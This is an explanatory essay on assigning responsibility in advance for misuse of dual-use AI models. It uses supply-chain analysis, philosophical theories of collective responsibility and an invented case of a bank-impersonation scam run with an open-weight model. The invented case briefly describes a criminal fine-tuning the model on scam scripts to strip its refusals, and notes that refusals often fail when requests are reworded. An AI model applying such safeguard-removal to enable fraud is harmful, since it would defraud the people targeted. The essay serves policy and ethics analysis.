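# Assigning responsibility in advance for the misuse of dual-use AI systems

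## What does it mean to assign responsibility for misuse in advance?

A dual-use AI system is a model or product that people can use for both legitimate purposes and serious harm. A language model uses much the same skill to draft a polite reminder to a late-paying customer as to draft a convincing message from a fake bank. The person who uses such a system to commit a crime usually did not build it and is often hard to find. Lawmakers, companies and scholars have therefore looked for ways to decide in advance who must do what to prevent misuse, and who is accountable if it happens anyway.

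Ex ante allocation means deciding, before a system is built or released and so before any harm, who must do what. Ex post responsibility concerns who must answer, take blame or pay once the harm has happened. Settling one does not settle the other, and most of the difficulty lies in working out how the two are connected.

### Dual use and misuse

Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term "dual use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. People who work on arms control and export control still use it for anything with both a civilian and a military use. A broader sense covers any technology with a good (or at least not bad) main purpose and a harmful secondary use that its developers did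 not intend. Only the broader sense is much help here, because misuse such as fraud need not be military and, as Righetti and Boulanin point out, military use need not be misuse.

Official definitions can be narrower. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from an office of the US standards agency NIST, covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that they do. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, which seems right because dual use depends on what a model can do, regardless of what its developer allows. The size threshold is less useful here, because a scam may not need a model that large, and the draft acknowledges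 that smaller models can also do harm.

A developer cannot simply remove the capabilities that enable misuse and keep the useful ones. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026), a workshop paper on simulating societies with language models, draws on earlier research to argue that abilities built for helpful assistance also lower the cost and expertise that scams require.

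Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, which makes the user the adversary. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from misalignment (the AI system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend), mistakes (the system causes harm without knowing it) and structural risks (harm results from the interaction of many parties, and no single one is at fault).

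Their definition also requires the misuse to go against the developer's intent. It is better to drop that requirement here, because it would exclude a company that sold a model built for scams. Whether a developer did anything to prevent a use is also one of the things an allocation of duties is supposed to govern.

Misuse makes responsibility hard to assign because an AI system can contribute to harm without malfunctioning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes misuse as a case where the user supplies the harmful objective and the system may do exactly as instructed. What the user can then accomplish depends on the user's own ability, the AI's ability, and whatever outside access the two have together. This relation is only schematic. Nobody has calibrated it, and AI assistance doesn't always help. After a brake failure, investigators can look for a defect in the car, but when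 a model writes a flawless fraudulent letter on request, they have to ask whether anyone had a duty to make it refuse, keep it from that customer, or monitor what he did with it.

### Who knows what along the chain

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI supply chain that runs from the developer, through one or more firms that adapt the model for a particular purpose, to the user, and finally to the recipient, who is affected by the system but has no part in producing those effects. The paper calls the firms that adapt the model "deployers", but the EU's AI Act uses that word for the user, so "adapter" is clearer.

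The developer alone controls the original model's training, and it decides how to release the model. It knows more than anyone about the model's limits and failures. But it doesn't know what people will do with the model, and it cannot list every possible use of a general-purpose one.

Adapters modify a released model or build it into a product. They are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, but they know the setting in which the model will be used. They can add or remove safeguards.

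Hosts store, distribute or run models for others. A model-sharing site knows which files it carries, which accounts uploaded them and what complaints it has received. It controls its terms of service and can take files down, but it can't see what customers do with the files after downloading them. A cloud company that runs the model on its own machines can see more.

Then there is the user, who knows what the system is for this time.

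Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete picture, and that placing every obligation on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They are discussing autonomous systems that err while serving a user, such as a bank, that wants to comply with the rules. Misuse makes the problem worse because the person who best knows what the system is being used for has every reason to hide it, so nobody upstream will learn the fact that would have made prevention easy. When many people contribute, responsibility can seem to belong to the group but to none of its members, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

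### An invented fraud

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model and releases it as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters. The company's acceptable use policy forbids fraud. A criminal uses a false name to download the model from a model-sharing site, trains it further on old scam scripts until it stops refusing to write scams, and runs it on his own computers. Over three months, it writes personal messages to 400,000 people that appear to come from their banks. Six thousand of them pay a total of $30 million. The police never identify the criminal.

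What could each of the three have done beforehand?

The company had the most options. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft suggests, among other measures, training a model to refuse harmful requests and using training methods that make the refusals harder to remove later. The company could also have had its own staff try to run a scam with the model before anyone else could use it. These measures would have helped somewhat, but the draft says that safeguards are often brittle and that a model trained to refuse will often comply if the user rewords the request. Refusals work especially badly against fraud, because a request for a message from a bank looks much the same whether or not it comes from a bank.

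The company's bigger decision was how to release the model. If it had kept the model on its own servers and sold access, it could have used the measures that Shah and colleagues describe: monitoring for abuse, restricting accounts that repeatedly set off alarms, and reserving the most dangerous abilities for vetted customers. The draft recommends considering a period of hosted access before releasing the weights, because the options for withdrawing a model or stopping its spread are severely limited afterwards. The company therefore had its best chance to prevent the misuse before the criminal had done anything.

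The site could have written terms against fraud, opened a channel for reports and removed versions of the model that people advertised for scams. None of that would have done much against this criminal, who downloaded an ordinary file and uploaded nothing. The site could also have checked who was downloading, though he might have got past that with a false name. Righetti and Boulanin list this kind of controlled access, based on the "know your customer" principle used in banking, among the options between fully open and fully closed release.

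The criminal could have refrained, and the law already required him to. His case shows why placing a duty on users, though obviously right, is not enough, because that duty restrains only people whom the law can reach and who have something to lose.

It would also be a mistake to attribute the whole $30 million to the model. As the U.S. AI Safety Institute stresses, serious harm often comes at the end of a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. This fraud also required a list of addresses and bank accounts to receive the money. The criminal might have committed a smaller fraud with tools he already had, which is why the draft focuses on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already existed.

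### A duty before, an answer after

"The company is responsible for its model" can mean that the company has a duty to carry out, as it would before release, or that it has something to answer for, as it would after someone has used the model for fraud. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the question "What is a person responsible for?" can likewise be about who was at fault or about someone's duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets the duty sense aside and deals only with whether people can properly be held accountable for what they did.

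The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divided responsibility more finely. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts his division to AI and distinguishes four senses of responsibility, which the invented fraud can illustrate.

| Sense | Meaning | In the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being one of the causes of an outcome | The criminal, and arguably the company and the site |
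| Role | Having tasks or duties that go with a position | The company's duty to test, if it has one; the site's duty to act on reports, if it has one |
| Legal liability | Being open to punishment or to a claim for compensation | The criminal; the company or the site only if further conditions hold |
| Moral | Being an author of the outcome, and perhaps deserving blame | The criminal; the others only if they had a choice, could have foreseen the harm and fell short of a standard of care |

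Assigning responsibility in advance means assigning role responsibility, which looks forward, while liability and moral responsibility look back. Causal responsibility is mostly a precondition for liability and moral responsibility, and a weak one because it is easily met. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Publishing the model may well meet this test, and so may selling the criminal his computer.

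Assigning a duty in advance settles only part of the question of liability. In negligence, the ordinary route to compensation in English-speaking legal systems, a claimant has to establish that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. An advance allocation supplies the duty and may make the breach much easier to prove, but the claimant must still establish causation and scope.

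Say that the company had a duty to test whether its model would help with bank scams, and skipped the test. It is in breach. But would the test have led to a change that stopped a man who was going to retrain the model anyway? If not, the company broke its duty and still does not owe the victims their $30 million. Now say that it ran every test, fixed what it found and released the model with care. Six thousand people have still lost their money, and the company has done nothing wrong. A breach without liability and a loss without a breach are both perfectly possible. (A legislature can close part of this gap with strict liability, under which a party pays without any proof of carelessness, but that is a further choice and not something that follows from having set a duty.)

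Accountability is a middle position between having a duty and deserving blame. Someone who is accountable for an outcome owes an explanation for it, and deserves blame only if that explanation fails.

A government can assign a duty by passing a law, but it seems unable to make a person guilty by decree. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* defends only the assignment of duties. It argues that people sometimes reach moral goals more efficiently by giving different responsibilities to different people or institutions. For instance, governments or expert bodies might assess the possible uses of research and leave scientists free to pursue science within the resulting rules. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* goes further and holds that, under certain conditions, a person is responsible when an institution fairly ascribes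 responsibility to that person. This position depends largely on what counts as fair. On the common view, which the philosophers van de Poel and Sand examine, nobody can be responsible for things beyond their control, though the amount and kind of control required may differ for having a duty, owing an explanation and deserving blame.

### Three tests for an allocation

Any proposal for dividing up these duties has to pass three tests.

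1. Answerability: every serious misuse leaves someone answerable besides a culprit whom nobody can trace.
2. Ability: whoever holds the duty could have acted on it.
3. Consequences: somebody can detect a breach, and the breach costs the duty-holder something.

Relying on fraud law alone does not meet the standard of answerability, as the invented case shows. Being answerable does not necessarily mean having to pay, so the standard is less harsh than it may look. A company that fulfilled all its duties can answer by showing that it did.

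Porter and colleagues address ability with criteria for a well-assigned role: the duty should be clearly stated, fit the context, require effort in proportion to the need, be achievable in practice, and not conflict with the holder's other duties. These criteria rule out a duty to prevent all fraud, but might allow a duty to test before release whether the model helps to impersonate a bank, keep the results, and delay the release if it does.

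Experts tend to assign responsibility to developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and rated governments and regulators about as high. They gave users a moderate rating at most, and providers of computing infrastructure a comparatively low one. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the study defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. A 5 could therefore mean that developers ought to act, that they are able to, or that they help to cause the harm, and an allocation of responsibility has to distinguish between these.

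Consequences may be the hardest of the three to secure. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) examined US securities filings, in which companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would care about and may face liability for misleading statements. It found 1,901 AI incidents for which the company involved had filed both before and after. In half of them, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. These omissions are partly by design, because harm to outsiders belongs in a filing only if it threatens the company's finances, so a duty to disclose gets companies to report what the recipient can punish. Disclosure can work, and the paper cites US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. It also cites a comparison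 of developers' model documentation with recorded incidents, which found that developers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation.

The tests conflict with one another. A rule that the company must pay for every fraud committed with its model does well on answerability and consequences, but badly on ability once the model's files are on a stranger's computer. A rule that everyone must take reasonable care requires nothing impossible, but an inspector would struggle to tell who had broken it. A more precise duty is easier to inspect, but it also covers less. If the required test covers only fake messages from banks and the next criminal poses as a grandson in trouble, the company can show that it complied fully and may have nothing more to answer for.

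## Why can responsibility disappear when many people contribute?

In the hypothetical fraud, the company released a model, the site distributed it and the criminal used it. Philosophers have argued since 1980 that responsibility can shrink, and occasionally disappear, as more people contribute to a harm. Setting a duty in advance can remove some of the causes of this, but not all of them.

### From government offices to software

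In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The usual answers were to blame whoever stood highest in the hierarchy or everyone collectively. Thompson thought that both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether that official acted freely and knowingly.

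That approach has to deal with the excuse, which comes easily to anyone in a chain, that someone else would have done it if they hadn't. The model-sharing site could argue that the criminal would have found the file elsewhere. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. He concedes that even after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the harm can be far larger than the sum of their faults.

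The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are the habit of dismissing "bugs" as unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them in the terms of service. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) updates the four barriers for machine learning. Bugs matter less in cases of misuse, because the system may have worked perfectly. Blaming the computer also matters less, because people can blame the criminal instead.

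Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defined the problem more strictly in a 2015 book, quoted in a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. On their definition, it arises when we can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible. Thompson had started from the difficulty of finding the responsible person, but this definition applies only when there is no such person.

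The book describes a version of the problem for each of five senses of responsibility, including obligation. The problem of many hands can therefore affect duties as well as blame. For example, everyone may agree that "the industry" ought to keep scam tools off model-sharing sites, even though no particular firm has the job of doing it.

### When one contributor is responsible

Whether responsibility disappears or is only hard to trace depends on what makes someone responsible. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, the philosophers Braham and van Hees use game theory to state three conditions for responsibility that they consider part of ordinary moral thinking.

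First, the person must be an agent, able to plan and to tell right from wrong. Second, the person's act must have been a cause of the outcome in the weak sense that Porter and colleagues use, meaning a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions. For example, when a board of five votes unanimously to release a model, no single vote changes the result. But three votes are enough to release it, and each vote is a necessary part of some group of three, so all five are causes. Third, the person must have had another option that was less likely to make them a cause.

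The third condition matters most, and it compares the "avoidance potential" of the person's options. An option's avoidance potential is the total probability that the person assigns to the combinations of other people's actions in which that option would not be a cause of the harm. Someone who caused the harm is responsible for it if another option had a higher avoidance potential than the one they chose, even if they could not have prevented the harm.

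Sometimes nobody meets all three conditions. For example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Both helped to cause the missed meeting, but neither could have made a choice with a better chance of avoiding it. Each is responsible for where they went, but the missed meeting is a responsibility void, because neither is responsible for it.

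### Voids, fragments and dictators

Responsibility can also fragment rather than disappear, leaving people responsible for different features of the same result. Braham and van Hees imagine a hiring committee choosing between two social choice theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. Alice's supporter is responsible for the job going to a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but not for it going to a man. Charlie's supporter is responsible for the job going to a man, but not for it going to a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

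Their theorem shows that any procedure that can never produce either a void or fragmentation has a dictator, meaning one person who can force any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do. The proof assumes at least three possible outcomes and shows that, for each one, the smallest group able to force it has only one member. Two people cannot each have the power to force a different outcome, so the same person can force every outcome.

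Nobody in the fraud has that kind of power. The company can prevent the fraud by keeping the model to itself but can't make it happen, and the criminal can't carry it out without a model. Any arrangement among them must therefore allow for a void or fragmentation in at least some course of events, though not necessarily in all. A law that places all liability on one party (channelling) doesn't change this, because it changes who pays without changing who controls the outcome.

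Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to a responsibility void, and that seems right for AI. A void lets culpable managers escape responsibility, and Braham and van Hees use the Bhopal gas leak to show what is at stake. Fragmentation only means that different people answer for different things, as one would expect if they had different jobs. The site might answer for letting the criminal download the model under a false name, and the company for the model's ability to write like a bank. The drawback is that someone has to decide how much each failing matters, and anyone who wants a smaller share of the blame will dispute the decision.

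A related result suggests that the chain's structure is less of a problem than it looks. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study decisions with two possible outcomes and count a person as responsible if, at some point, they could have guaranteed the other outcome. In one of their examples, the President must authorise the launch of American Minuteman missiles, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. All three people are responsible if the missiles are launched, because any one of them could have prevented it, but nobody is responsible if they are not, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch. Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows what has already happened, such gaps disappear only if every path the decision can take includes a moment when one person can settle it either way.

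Suppose the company and the site could each have blocked the fraud. This case has the same structure as the missile launch, so the gap in responsibility arises when the fraud doesn't happen. Nobody can take full credit for that outcome, but this matters little. It is good for every party in a chain to be able to block the harm, as long as they all know what the others have done.

### Two companies that rely on each other

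Often they don't know. The following illustration uses invented numbers and a simpler version of the fraud, in which either company could have stopped it. The developer could have added safeguards that the criminal couldn't remove, and the host could have screened the people who download models. The harm requires release without safeguards, hosting without screening, and misuse, and in this case all three happen.

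All three parties caused the fraud, because no two of them would have been enough without the third. But the developer was certain that the host screened its users, and the host was certain that the developer had built in safeguards. Both had good grounds, such as the other's published policy and years of keeping to it. As far as the developer could tell, its chance of contributing to a fraud was zero with or without safeguards. It had no option that lowered this chance, so it is not responsible, and the same reasoning applies to the host. The criminal alone is responsible, because he could have avoided contributing by not committing fraud.

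One person is responsible, so this is not strictly a void. But the police can't find him, and neither of the two companies they can find is responsible.

A slightly less trusting developer might think there is a 0.1 chance that the host doesn't screen, and a 0.01 chance that someone misuses the model if the host doesn't.

| Developer's belief about the host | Chance of contributing without safeguards | Chance with safeguards | Responsible for the fraud? |
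|---|---|---|---|
| Justifiably certain that it screens | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.1 chance that it doesn't | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 0 | Yes |

The excuse is fragile because, on this account, seeing any chance of a lapse at another firm defeats it, even a chance of one in a thousand. Few executives could honestly claim to see no chance at all.

Even an account this demanding does not condemn everyone who takes a tiny risk, because it requires the safer option to be a reasonable one. Braham and van Hees include this requirement in their general account, but their theorem assumes that every option is reasonable. If safeguards would have driven away half of the developer's honest customers to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk, the developer could argue that the safeguards were not a reasonable option. Real disputes are more likely to be about whether the safer option was reasonable than about certainty.

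A different account would reject the developer's excuse that it trusted the host. Where people lack information, Naumov and Tao follow earlier work in requiring that a responsible person had a way to prevent the outcome and knew what it was. The developer knew that safeguards would have stopped the fraud whatever the host did, so on this test its trust in the host is irrelevant. This seems too strict. A driver who goes through a green light knows that he could prevent a collision by stopping, but he is entitled to assume that the cross traffic will stop at red. Responsibility should depend on whether one company is entitled to rely on another in the same way, and a duty can change whether it is.

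### A duty to check

Suppose that each company must verify the other's precautions before relying on them. The developer has to obtain evidence that the host's screening works, and the host has to test whether the model refuses to write scams. A developer that skips its check can no longer be justifiably certain that the host screens, so it has to allow for some chance that the host doesn't, which puts it in the second row of the table. If both companies check properly, each discovers that the other has done nothing, so neither can go on believing that harm is impossible. If the fraud happens anyway, at least one company skipped its check, did it badly, ignored the result or deceived the other, and so shares responsibility with the criminal.

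Braham and van Hees once argued that responsibility voids based on false but justified beliefs require such peculiar conditions that they are not worth worrying about. They later conceded that this argument is unconvincing outside committees. AI supply chains support the concession, because firms in them know little about each other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who can put things right when AI causes harm, describes chains with so few common standards and records that each participant can plausibly blame another. It calls this a "nobody's fault" environment.

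Checking also has limits, because a firm that uses an AI system may not know about a risk that its suppliers created. Reed and colleagues give three reasons for this. The suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably to protect commercial secrets. They may not know that they created the risk. Or the risk may arise from the way several firms' components interact, and appear only in use. A duty to check helps when suppliers withhold information, if they also have a duty to disclose it. It does little when suppliers don't know they created the risk, and when the risk comes from interacting components, someone needs to test the whole system.

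The two companies could also start relying on each other's checks, which would recreate the original problem one level up. Thompson's remedy, designed for single organisations, is to appoint particular overseers after a failure has exposed a weakness. They are responsible for watching for that weakness and recommending changes, and if they don't, "we will know whom to blame". The overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because inside knowledge often comes from friends in the organisation. Thompson admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more. The remedy is also harder to apply along a supply chain, where no single company can appoint an overseer for the rest.

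### Holding the group responsible

The illustration treated each company as a person. Braham and van Hees write only about individual people, so this needs a defence. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers one by arguing that an organised group can be responsible for a decision even when none of its members is.

His argument rests on a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) present it as a hiring decision in *The problem of no hands*, but it could also be a decision to release a model. Suppose a company releases a model if, for each of three criteria, at least two of three managers find that the model meets it.

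| | Passes fraud tests? | Refusals hard to remove? | Host screens users? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every manager thinks the company should withhold the model, yet the company releases it. Pettit concludes that no manager is responsible for the decision. Braham and van Hees disagree. Any manager could have made release less likely by voting "no" on all three criteria, including the two they thought the model met. If such insincere voting is a legitimate option, all three managers are responsible.

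Duijf and Van De Putte show that both sides are partly right. If insincere voting is allowed, this procedure can't produce a void, but some other procedures that decide by criteria still can. They prove that a procedure is safe if its decision rule is monotonic, which means roughly that a "yes" on any criterion always pushes the decision in the same direction. Release rules are usually monotonic. A rule that approves a model only if it has exactly one of two filters, because the filters interfere with each other, is not. Under that rule, a manager who wants to stop the release can't tell which way to vote without knowing what the others think. Companies can therefore prevent these voids by choosing monotonic internal rules, although this doesn't correct false beliefs about another company.

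Pettit's best-known real case is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. List (2019) recounts in *Group Responsibility* that an inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy about safety, yet nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List agrees with Pettit that such a company can be responsible in its own right. But he warns that the undesirability of gaps in responsibility does not prove that a group is responsible, since morality may simply have such gaps.

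On List's account, a group can be held responsible only if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has access to the information it needs, and has control over its choices. A well-organised company can meet these conditions, but a crowd of pedestrians in an accidental stampede cannot.

The developer, the host and the criminal are much more like the crowd. They have no common aim or way of making decisions together, and the criminal is working against the other two. Pettit's argument therefore makes it reasonable to hold each company responsible, however its managers voted, but the three still don't form a larger group that could answer for the chain. List suggests that a powerful organisation should have to show that it is fit to be held responsible before it receives a licence to operate. That would help if the void was inside the developer, but not if it arose because two well-run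 companies had each trusted the other.

The two companies may better fit a category that Van de Poel and his colleagues call "occasional collections". According to *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, these are groups with no common aim that we can still reasonably expect to organise to avoid harm. Developers and hosts could be expected to agree on who screens for what, so on this view the two companies may be at fault for never having discussed it.

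### Limits of an idealised model

The mathematics is less conclusive than it might appear. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009), an early draft of the theory, assumes that people know everyone's options and what would result from every combination, and are uncertain only about what others will do. The developer of a general-purpose model knows much less, since it cannot list the uses of its product.

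The theory also leaves open where people's probabilities come from. A developer with conveniently optimistic beliefs would escape responsibility unless those beliefs had to be justified. Thompson's standard is useful here because it doesn't excuse ignorance that is deliberate or negligent. To be responsible, executives don't have to foresee the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind are likely. A developer that knows model-sharing sites sometimes fail to screen therefore can't claim it had no reason to suspect a particular site.

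Before any calculation, someone also has to decide who counts as a player. Braham and van Hees borrow an example in which a man promises to water a neighbour's plant, forgets, and the plant dies. The Queen of England didn't water it either, and she escapes blame only because nobody counted her as a player. If an analysis of the fraud includes the developer and the host but omits the banks, the phone companies and the firm that rented out the computers, that choice already settles much of who can be held responsible.

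The theory's main limitation for this subject is that it leaves out formal roles and offices, which are what assigning responsibility in advance creates. A duty can enter the calculation only indirectly, by affecting which beliefs are justified or which options are reasonable. The duty to check affects which beliefs are justified.

### How AI engineers see their part

Do people who build AI rely on each other as the illustration supposes? Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and others who work on AI systems, mostly for about an hour each. They found them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals from participants. The interviewees came from eight companies, ranging from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, and from three universities and six open-source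 projects. The sample spanned four continents and included one woman.

The participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they almost always thought that dealing with it was the job of someone elsewhere in the chain. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity has been standard since the 1970s for good technical reasons, but it also leads people to think that whatever lies outside their part is not their concern.

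People distanced themselves from responsibility in different ways, depending on their place in the chain. Someone near the top compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making machines whose customer had gone on to make gun barrels. He couldn't see how he was supposed to prevent the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer in the middle had built machine translation demonstrations from existing components. He declined full responsibility for the underlying framework, which others had written. He also expected the next engineer to know about biased output, and thought final responsibility lay with the client. Near the bottom, a technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

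In the illustration, each company believes that the other has acted. The engineers mostly believed only that acting was someone else's job, a weaker belief that excuses them much less. The translation engineer had no evidence that the next person would correct the bias. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, he would have to allow for some chance that nobody would, and he would be responsible if he had a reasonable way to reduce that chance. The interviews therefore suggest that genuine responsibility voids are rarer than the feeling of not being responsible.

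The interviews can't show how common that feeling is, because Widder and Nafus used a small, non-random sample. Many of the harms participants discussed, such as biased output, were not deliberate misuse. Interviews also record how people think about their work, which may differ from what they do.

Some participants did quite a lot to limit misuse. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn a face-detection tool into one that identifies people. The engineer who described this knew that anyone could still train such a system, but thought it worth making harder. Another participant's team kept putting off a project to track the movements of garment workers until the client gave up.

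Nearly half of the participants also brought up privacy laws or similar structures in their industry or company, which gave them a shared vocabulary and set procedures. Work on harms not covered by such rules often went undone or fell to contractors. One participant had no time set aside for responsible AI in a normal week because nobody above him had told him to worry about it.

Widder and Nafus consider three ways forward. Companies could keep the modules and pass along documentation, with each firm adding what it knows. They could strengthen the connections between firms by requiring such documentation in contracts and having customers routinely question their suppliers. Or they could give up modularity and build each system together with the people it will affect. The third option would be hard to reconcile with a general-purpose model, which appeals because strangers can use it for things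 its developer never thought of. The second comes closest to a duty to check, and Widder and Nafus point out that customers already commonly ask such questions in supply chains for physical goods.

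## Can a developer be responsible for what someone else chooses to do?

The engineer who compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making machines had a better excuse than most of his colleagues. He argued that the customer was responsible for making the gun barrels, not that someone further down the chain would catch the problem. The company in the hypothetical fraud can make the same argument more strongly, because a man it had never heard of decided to defraud people, knew exactly what he was doing, and had to train the model to stop refusing before he could start.

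### Where blame seems to stop

An intervening agent is someone whose free choice comes between an earlier actor's conduct and the harm. The objection to holding developers responsible is that when an intervening agent does wrong freely and knowingly, the blame falls on that agent and not on anyone who acted earlier.

This is a strong objection. Nobody blames the water when a badly built dam bursts, but the criminal, unlike water, could have stopped at any point in those three months. An account that treats his theft as one more effect of the release leaves out the fact that he chose it. Any theory of responsibility also needs a point at which to stop tracing causes, and the objection supplies one. Without such a point, whoever taught the criminal to write could be held responsible along with the developer, since teaching him and publishing the model both helped to cause the fraud.

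The philosopher Thomas Douglas describes the objection in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). A scientist publishes work meant to help cure cancer, and someone else uses it for biological warfare. On this view, the scientist is at most an accomplice, so she might give that outcome less weight than the good she does without anyone else's help. Douglas doesn't say whether this discount is justified, but he suggests how to include one in an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

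Discounting harm caused through another person's wrongdoing can change whether a release's benefits outweigh its expected harm. Suppose, in an invented example, that a release is worth $20 million to honest users and carries a 0.8 chance of a $30 million fraud. The expected loss is $24 million, which exceeds the benefit by $4 million. If harm caused through someone else's wrongdoing counts for only half, the loss falls to $12 million and the release comes out $8 million ahead.

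The discount makes sense as a judgment about how much blame the company deserves. But victims lose the same money whether the cause is a thief or a software bug, so it is much harder to see why a pensioner's savings should get less protection from the thief. The objection is therefore a better reason to limit a developer's blame after a fraud than to excuse it from taking precautions beforehand. Its defenders can still reply that precautions cost money, and ask why a software company should have a duty to prevent other people's crimes when most people don't think they have one.

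### Supplying the means

The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, in another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, answers that the company has supplied something the criminal uses. She compares two cases. In the first, the Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless a woman reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. She refuses, foreseeing the torture, but her refusal doesn't give the Gestapo the means to do it. In the second, a woman takes a job as a bartender, knowing that however careful she is, she will almost certainly serve someone who then drives drunk and may kill somebody. The bartender has helped make that harm possible. Uniacke thinks the bartender's case is closer to dual use.

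She proposes that I am responsible for the bad effect of another person's action if I can reasonably foresee that effect and my own action gives that person the means or opportunity. "Responsible" here means that I have to consider the effect when deciding what to do, can be called on to answer for it, and bear some blame if I have no justification or excuse. It also gives me a stronger duty to try to prevent the harm than a bystander has.

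The company meets both conditions, since any developer of language models knows that people use them for scams. But this doesn't mean that it should have withheld the model, just as Uniacke's bartender doesn't have to quit. Uniacke draws on the doctrine of double effect, under which a person may sometimes cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend. The act must be acceptable in itself, the harm must be neither the aim nor the means to it, and the good must be important enough to compensate for the harm. The person must also achieve the good without the harm if possible. This last requirement is difficult for the company, because it could have sold access from its own servers instead of releasing the weights.

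Seumas Miller, also writing in Rappert and Selgelid, defends a "no means to harm" principle that one should not foreseeably provide others with the means to intentionally do great harm if they will do so given the chance. The principle isn't absolute, since people may properly give guns to the police. It also doesn't cover everything that someone could use as a weapon. Miller excludes the first baseball bat, because people had long been hitting each other with solid objects. He reserves "dual use" for science or technology that offers a means of harm that is new in kind or degree and on a very large scale.

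The fraud is a borderline case on both counts. It cost its victims an average of $5,000 each, which is bad but hardly comparable to Miller's examples of engineered viruses and atomic bombs. Pretending to be a bank is also an old trick, though one man writing personally to 400,000 people might count as new.

Miller accepts part of the objection. An intervening agent may diminish the earlier person's responsibility for the outcome, and the earlier person may have none if the outcome is improbable, far in the future and dependent on many intervening agents. But diminished responsibility need not be zero, and the criminal's full responsibility doesn't rule out the company's, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them. In Miller's example, five men each stab a sixth man once and kill him, and each is fully responsible for the death although no single stabbing was necessary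 or sufficient for it. The five were at least acting together, however, unlike the company and the criminal. Miller also separates responsibility for an outcome from responsibility for failing to take adequate precautions against it, and thinks that many dual-use cases are of the second kind. If the company did anything wrong, that seems the right description of its fault, which would be carelessness rather than theft.

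### How much care is due

In *Taking due care* (2008), the bioethicist Frida Kuhlau and her colleagues examined some of the duties that others had proposed for life scientists worried about bioterrorism. They concluded that scientists were not responsible for preventing bioterrorism or responding to it. They found it more reasonable to expect scientists to consider the possible bad consequences of their research, protect access to sensitive materials and knowledge, and report activities of concern. According to the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics at Uppsala, Kuhlau added in her later thesis that scientists should be prepared to occasionally limit the spread of their results.

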